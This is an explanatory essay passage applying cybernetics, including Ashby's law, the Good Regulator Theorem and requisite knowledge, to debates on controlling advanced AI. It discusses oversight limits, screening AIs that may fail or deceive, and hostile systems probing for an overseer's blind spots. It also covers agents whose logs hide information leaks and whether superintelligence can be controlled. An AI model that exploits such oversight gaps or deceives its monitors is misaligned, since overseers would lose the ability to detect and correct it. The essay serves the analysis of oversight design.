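H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − ΔH_open

For tables like Ashby's, the two terms agree. ΔH_open is the logarithm of the largest number of times any outcome occurs in a single column. If no outcome repeats within a column, ΔH_open is zero and the result is again Ashby's bound.

The one-bit-for-one-bit slogan needs some care. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, defines ΔH_open as the maximum over all possible starting distributions, not just the actual one. The difference matters in this table if its four rows are equally likely.

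| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | a | c |
| 3 | b | a |
| 4 | c | a |

Without looking, R can lower the entropy from 2 bits to only 1.5. With one bit of information, enough to tell the top two rows from the bottom two, R can get *a* every time, a 1.5-bit improvement over the blind result. The theorem still holds, because α would remove a full bit if the state were always 1 or 2, so ΔH_open is 1 bit and the limit is 2 bits.

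The theorem assumes a fixed starting distribution, a fixed set of actions and a single step of control, but allows actions to have random effects. In a chaotic system, every available action may increase the uncertainty. ΔH_open is then negative, and the controller has to gather information just to keep the uncertainty from growing. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis from entropy to more general convex cost functions.

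### Regulation as compression

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) treats the world W and the regulator R as computer programs, without using a distribution over states. The two programs interact for a fixed number of steps and leave a record, such as a list of temperatures. The complexity of a record is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A good thermostat leaves a nearly constant record, which a short program can print. Without the thermostat, the temperature follows the weather, so the shortest program is longer. Δ is the difference between the two lengths.

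Ruffini says that R contains a model of W if knowing R shortens the best description of W. The saving in bits is M(W:R). He proves that the probability of any particular world and regulator, given the record, is at most

C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

where C is a constant. If Δ is 100 bits and the two programs share 90, the limit is C/1,024. Ruffini concludes that successful regulation makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world. He assumes that both programs are deterministic, that nothing outside them interferes, and that each extra bit of program length halves a program's prior probability.

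This "model" need not be a working replica. Ruffini contrasts this with the internal model principle in control theory, under which perfect control of certain linear systems does require a copy of the process that generates the signals. An ordinary on/off thermostat has no such copy, and the temperature keeps cycling, but the thermostat can still count as a good regulator by his definition.

But the bound seems too weak to support Ruffini's conclusion. He derives a sharper version that also divides by 2 to the power of R's length, then drops this factor for simplicity. R cannot share more information with the world than it contains, apart from a small constant. A one-line program that leaves a drain open shares almost no information with the world, but it is also very short, so the sharper limit is no lower for it than for a long program that consists entirely of information about the world.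 Constant action therefore remains a possible explanation of good regulation.

### Agents with many goals

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem concerns knowledge of the current state, which in Ashby's game means knowing the row. Richens and colleagues studied knowledge of the table itself, which means knowing how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They proved that an agent able to reach enough different goals must have this knowledge, because an outsider can recover it from the agent's choices.

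The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a switch works with an unknown probability, and the agent must aim either for at most k successes in 100 presses or for more than k. Its first move commits it to one of these goals. A capable agent picks the more likely goal, so if its choice changes when k reaches about 70, the switch works about 70 percent of the time.

The agent need not be perfect. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for goals with up to n successive steps. If p is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered value is at most

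√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps. Reducing that bound to a tenth of its size requires goals of about 5,000 steps.

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, with fixed probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and does not choose at random. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

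A large range of goals rules out a regulator that always does the same thing, and a player of Ashby's game who has memorized how to get *a* but not *b*. A single goal gives no such guarantee, and neither do goals that the agent must achieve on the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on immediate goals places no useful limit on any transition probability. Their theorem therefore does not show that a thermostat has a world model. It shows that a capable agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

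*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything. For random agents in a fully observed environment, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate than one recovered from an agent that never randomizes. Cifuentes also proved a version that requires competence at far fewer goals.

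## Arguments about controlling advanced AI, 2020 to 2026

Writers who apply cybernetics to the control of advanced AI usually cite Ashby's law and the Good Regulator Theorem, not the law of requisite knowledge. Some base an argument on those two results, while others use them only as supporting evidence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites Ashby as well as Conant and Ashby, but nothing by Heylighen. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies six "canonical laws" of cybernetics to AI agents, and requisite knowledge isn't among them. Some of these writers still arrive at an idea close to the law of requisite knowledge.

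The cybernetic results have different implications depending on the role AI plays in Ashby's game. An AI may be the system people have to regulate, a source of disturbances they have to cope with, or the regulator.

### AI as the system to be regulated

Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), and again in a journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that keeps improving itself. Where human survival is at stake, he rejects partial safety and requires complete control. Much of his evidence consists of quotations on thirteen subjects, from control theory to astronomy, and he admits that he had to "cherry-pick" them. Part of his argument comes from cybernetics.

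1. Engineers can redesign any controlled system so that it has a separate regulator, so control theory applies even to a superintelligence.
2. Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator needs a model of the system it regulates.
3. People cannot model a superintelligence.
4. People therefore cannot control one.

Only the second step is based on a proof, and that step overstates the theorem. The theorem applies to regulators that are both optimal and as simple as possible, but a human overseer can be good enough without being either.

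The third step depends on what the model has to contain. Under the law of requisite knowledge, a regulator must know which actions counter the disturbances that matter. This knowledge can be far simpler than the system that causes the disturbances. For example, a chess referee can reject a program's illegal moves without being able to predict its next move.

Suppose an AI agent must ask permission for each of 1,000 actions a day, and one in a hundred, at random, would do harm. By the arithmetic in Shannon's noisy channel example, an overseer who answers every request correctly needs about 81 bits of information a day. The figure is small because there are only two answers and one of them is nearly always right. It does not measure how hard the information is to get. If harmful requests look just like harmless ones, the overseer may have to understand a great deal about the agent to tell them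 apart.

Buffering reduces the knowledge that control requires. If the agent works on a copy of a database, damage to the copy leaves the original intact, so nobody has to identify a harmful command before it runs.

Limiting what an AI can do reduces the variety of disturbances it can cause. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control a program that only plays noughts and crosses, but he regards restrictions on a superintelligence as temporary at best. Luuk has more confidence in such restrictions. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), he argues for restricting which actions an AI system may take and what it can find out, and he supports this with a simulation of agents that search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses.

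In the simulation, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise guesses. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

β + (1 − β)r

With r = 0.1, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91 percent of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19 percent of the time, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. As r approaches zero, the ratio rises toward its upper limit of 9. An agent with β = 0 corresponds to Heylighen and Joslyn's regulator that tries actions blindly.

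Luuk then made some steps wait for authorization. In the simulated digital setting, this cut the stronger agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the stronger agent wastes little time on bad hypotheses, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting. The limit on the ratio is derived from a model in which every test takes equally long for every agent and no agent avoids the authorization delay. A real superintelligence might avoid it. Luuk accepts that these bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital work, where tests are fast.

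Better tools might also help. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose a test for companies that use AI agents, in which the variety of human responses, multiplied by the gain from tools, must at least match the peak variety of the agents' behavior. As a rough illustration, if reviewers can handle 50 cases a day and the agents produce 1,000, the tools must multiply the reviewers' capacity by 20.

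However, a tool could reach this gain by approving or rejecting the other 950 cases at random, because the inequality counts responses whether or not they are correct. The law of requisite knowledge was meant to correct this omission. Telukunta and colleagues describe earlier uses of Ashby in AI governance as qualitative and offer their inequality as something an auditor could check. Adding a term for the tools' errors would make it a better check.

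### New and hostile systems

All these replies to Yampolskiy assume that someone knows how to counter each disturbance. A new kind of system may cause disturbances that nobody knows how to counter, and a hostile one may search for them.

Suppose a player in Ashby's three-row game knows the winning answers to rows 1 and 2 but always gives a losing answer to row 3. The player wins two rounds in three if D picks rows at random, but none if D notices the weakness and plays only row 3. The entropies in the law's formula depend on how often each disturbance occurs, so a regulator's good record against accidents is poor evidence of how it would do against an adversary. D might also find a new row with no *a* in any column, and then even perfect knowledge of the table would not help.

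The chess referee has the same problem. A program can beat its opponent without ever making an illegal move.

An AI tool that screens another AI's requests also needs regulating, because it can itself fail or deceive. Yampolskiy cites the related worry that an AI which switches on a more powerful AI faces its own control problem. This regress of regulators can stop at a screening program simple enough for people to check line by line, but such a program is likely to miss what a clever opponent does.

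Unlike Ashby's player, people have the advantage of designing the system they want to control and choosing its goals. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that people would have almost no chance against a superintelligence from outer space but that this is not the task. Yampolskiy replies that the first AI with general human-level ability will probably not come from researchers who care about safety. A large machine learning conference attracts over 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there draws perhaps 100, or 1 percent. He calculates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, they would have at most about a 9 percent chance of building such an AI first.

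This estimate is weak because it treats the first such system as the work of one randomly chosen attendee. Large teams build these systems, and a single team can include both kinds of researcher.

Yampolskiy's argument therefore doesn't prove that control is impossible. But anyone who expects control to succeed still needs to explain where the counteractions will come from, including those to whatever a capable opponent would choose to do. Pointing out that the Good Regulator Theorem is weak does not explain this.

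### AI as a source of disturbances

AIs can also disturb things that people are trying to keep stable, whether or not anyone is trying to regulate the AIs. Ashby wrote that a species survives mainly because its members block disturbances before they reach its genes. People surrounded by advanced AIs may need to protect their beliefs and values in a similar way. A regulator can do no more than its capacity as a channel allows, so how well people can protect them is limited by how fast they can take in what the AIs are doing and respond.

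People set an AI's policy, but its answers affect what they later want, so each side partly regulates the other. Ashby's game does not model this, because R's goal stays fixed while D makes its moves.

Chin and colleagues give examples that require no superintelligence. Fake evidence is easy to generate but hard for a court to check. Mass-produced papers have overwhelmed the people who screen scientific work, and one preprint archive now considers computer science review articles only after they have passed peer review elsewhere. This rule leaves the archive's moderators with the same capacity and moves the job of telling good papers from bad ones to journals and conferences, which have limits of their own.

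Even an honest AI can cause this problem. Suppose it refers every decision it is unsure about to a team that can settle 200 a day. If it refers 150 a day, the team keeps up, however complicated the rest of the AI's work becomes. If it refers 2,000, the team must either leave nine in ten unanswered or answer carelessly. The problem therefore depends on the rate of decisions that need a person, which need not grow with the system's complexity. That rate could even fall if the AI learned enough from a limited number of answers about what people want.

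Ashby derived the channel limit, but applying it to human culture is an analogy. Deriving it for culture would require listing the disturbances, estimating how often they occur and working out which need different responses. A thousand misleading messages that all need the same response, such as being deleted unread, may require very little channel capacity.

### AI as the regulator

In Yampolskiy's second argument, AI is the regulator rather than the system being regulated. A superintelligence faces a nearly infinite range of situations, so it would need to create new knowledge freely to have the variety that safety requires. He says that restricting its outputs would also take away that variety.

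This follows only if the AI needs every output it can produce. The butler can lose the whisky in his cellar without serving anyone worse, because it suits none of his guests. Chin and colleagues seem right to make the milder claim that rules that keep a subsystem's goals in line with those of the whole often reduce the responses open to it. How bad this trade-off is depends on which responses the rules remove.

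The law's formula implies that more outputs help a regulator only if they depend on the situation. *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* (2015) already made this point about AI. It noted that an agent could produce high entropy just by generating noise, but that only behavior informed by the environment counts toward requisite variety.

Wang and colleagues divide an AI agent's variety into the outputs it can produce and the internal states it can distinguish. They require both to be at least as large as the variety of the environment. They write that an agent with many outputs but poor internal representations "cannot select the right output".

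This condition is close to the law of requisite knowledge, but it concerns capacity. An agent could distinguish every situation and still connect each one to the wrong action, like the player who always forces the losing outcome *b*. The condition is also stricter than Ashby's law when one action works in many situations. It is better read as a design principle that borrows from Ashby than as a consequence of his theorem.

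One of Wang and colleagues' practical examples fits the law better than their inequality does. Language models that use tools, such as search engines or compilers, tend to repeat an earlier plan without taking account of the latest result. Such an agent may have plenty of tools and enough memory to represent the result, yet its next action barely depends on it. They suggest prompts that make the agent acknowledge the last result before it plans another step. In the law's terms, these prompts are an attempt to raise I(D;R) without adding variety.

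Mick Ashby (2019), in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, asked what a regulator needs in order to behave ethically. He is the archivist of the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, and he started from the Good Regulator Theorem and the law of requisite variety. He concluded that even a regulator with a model and enough variety may be ineffective, and he listed six requirements for an effective one:

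- purpose, in the form of clearly ranked goals
- truth about the past and present
- variety of possible actions
- predictability of what those actions will do
- intelligence to choose the best of them
- influence on the system

An ethical regulator also needs ranked rules of conduct, subsystems with integrity, and transparency. "Ethical" here means obeying a society's laws and rules, so the regulator can be no better than those laws and rules.

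Truth, predictability and intelligence together cover much of what Heylighen and Joslyn call knowledge. Separating them is useful because H(R|D) does not distinguish failures of one from failures of another. In Ashby's game, a player who misreads the row lacks truth, one who has forgotten the table lacks predictability, and one who sees the row and knows the table but still picks a losing column lacks intelligence.

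Mick Ashby multiplies scores for the six requirements, each between 0 and 1, to give a regulator's overall effectiveness. If one score is 0.1 and the rest are 1, the result is 0.1. He does not expect anyone to calculate meaningful values, so the product only illustrates how one weakness can make a regulator ineffective.

He found his requirements by examining sixteen systems, including a cash machine, a jury and a healthcare robot, and looking for ways to subvert them. He presents the full list as a theorem, with a proof that every requirement is necessary. The open drain in the cellar is a problem for this claim because it keeps the floor dry without any truth about the weather or intelligence to choose an action. The list is more convincing as a checklist for machines that must make decisions.

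He also denies that anyone can amplify variety, any more than they can amplify randomness. This seems to rule out the gain in the inequality that Telukunta and colleagues propose. The two views are compatible if the tool gathers information and makes its own choices. The tool then adds to the variety that people supply, but it is also another regulator that can choose wrongly.

### What a system can do and what it will do

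Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. One of their requirements for control is requisite variety, which they divide into intrinsic variety, or what a system can do, and effective variety, or what it will do given how it makes decisions. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but if its owner has set it never to run at full power, the room will still get cold. Chin and colleagues take Ashby's law to refer to effective variety.

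Chin and colleagues treat decisions as a mapping from what a system senses to what it does, much like Heylighen and Joslyn's map from disturbances to actions. In their account, a poor mapping is one cause of insufficient effective variety. But a heater that picks its settings at random has a poor mapping and still uses its whole range. Effective variety therefore mixes which actions a system uses with whether it uses them at the right time, and Chin and colleagues give no formula for separating the two.

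Chin and colleagues give the example of endoscopists who used AI continuously and became worse at detecting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They treat this as a loss of intrinsic variety. The doctors presumably had the same instruments and could do everything they had done before, but they had become worse at telling when to act, which is a loss of requisite knowledge.

Their example of the payments company Klarna is closer to a real loss of variety. Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. It reduced its workforce, then later started hiring again after admitting that it had gone too far. A company without enough staff has fewer responses available, no matter how well it knows which ones its customers need.

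Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, applies similar ideas to the legal oversight of AI agents. An overseer can regulate a legal condition only if a sensing channel detects violations, a decision rule determines the response, and an intervention follows. A single audit is not enough on its own, because it intervenes only once while the agents keep choosing new courses of action. Janssen calls this use of Ashby's law "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". Janssen also restricts the Good Regulator Theorem to overseers who can affect what happens next, which excludes auditors who only review past events.

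Its main argument concerns the sensing channel and does not depend on Ashby. For example, one AI agent is allowed to read confidential information about a deal, and another to send messages to a trading desk. A log records that the first agent read a file and the second sent a message, both with permission. It does not record the legally relevant fact, which is whether the message contained information from the file.

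This part of Janssen's argument is a derivation. If a leak and an innocent coincidence leave identical logs, an overseer who relies only on the logs cannot tell them apart and must respond to both in the same way. More entries of the same kind will not help. The log has to include the legal category of the information in the message and where that information came from. Even a log with these details may be false or arrive too late, so Janssen claims only that the details are necessary.

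Janssen has also planned an experiment in which three panels of experts will judge the same cases. The first will see plain logs, the second will also see where information came from, and the third will see the information's legal category as well. Janssen accepts that the criterion is false or trivial in this setting if the first panel does as well as the third on questions about how events are connected. No results have been reported yet.
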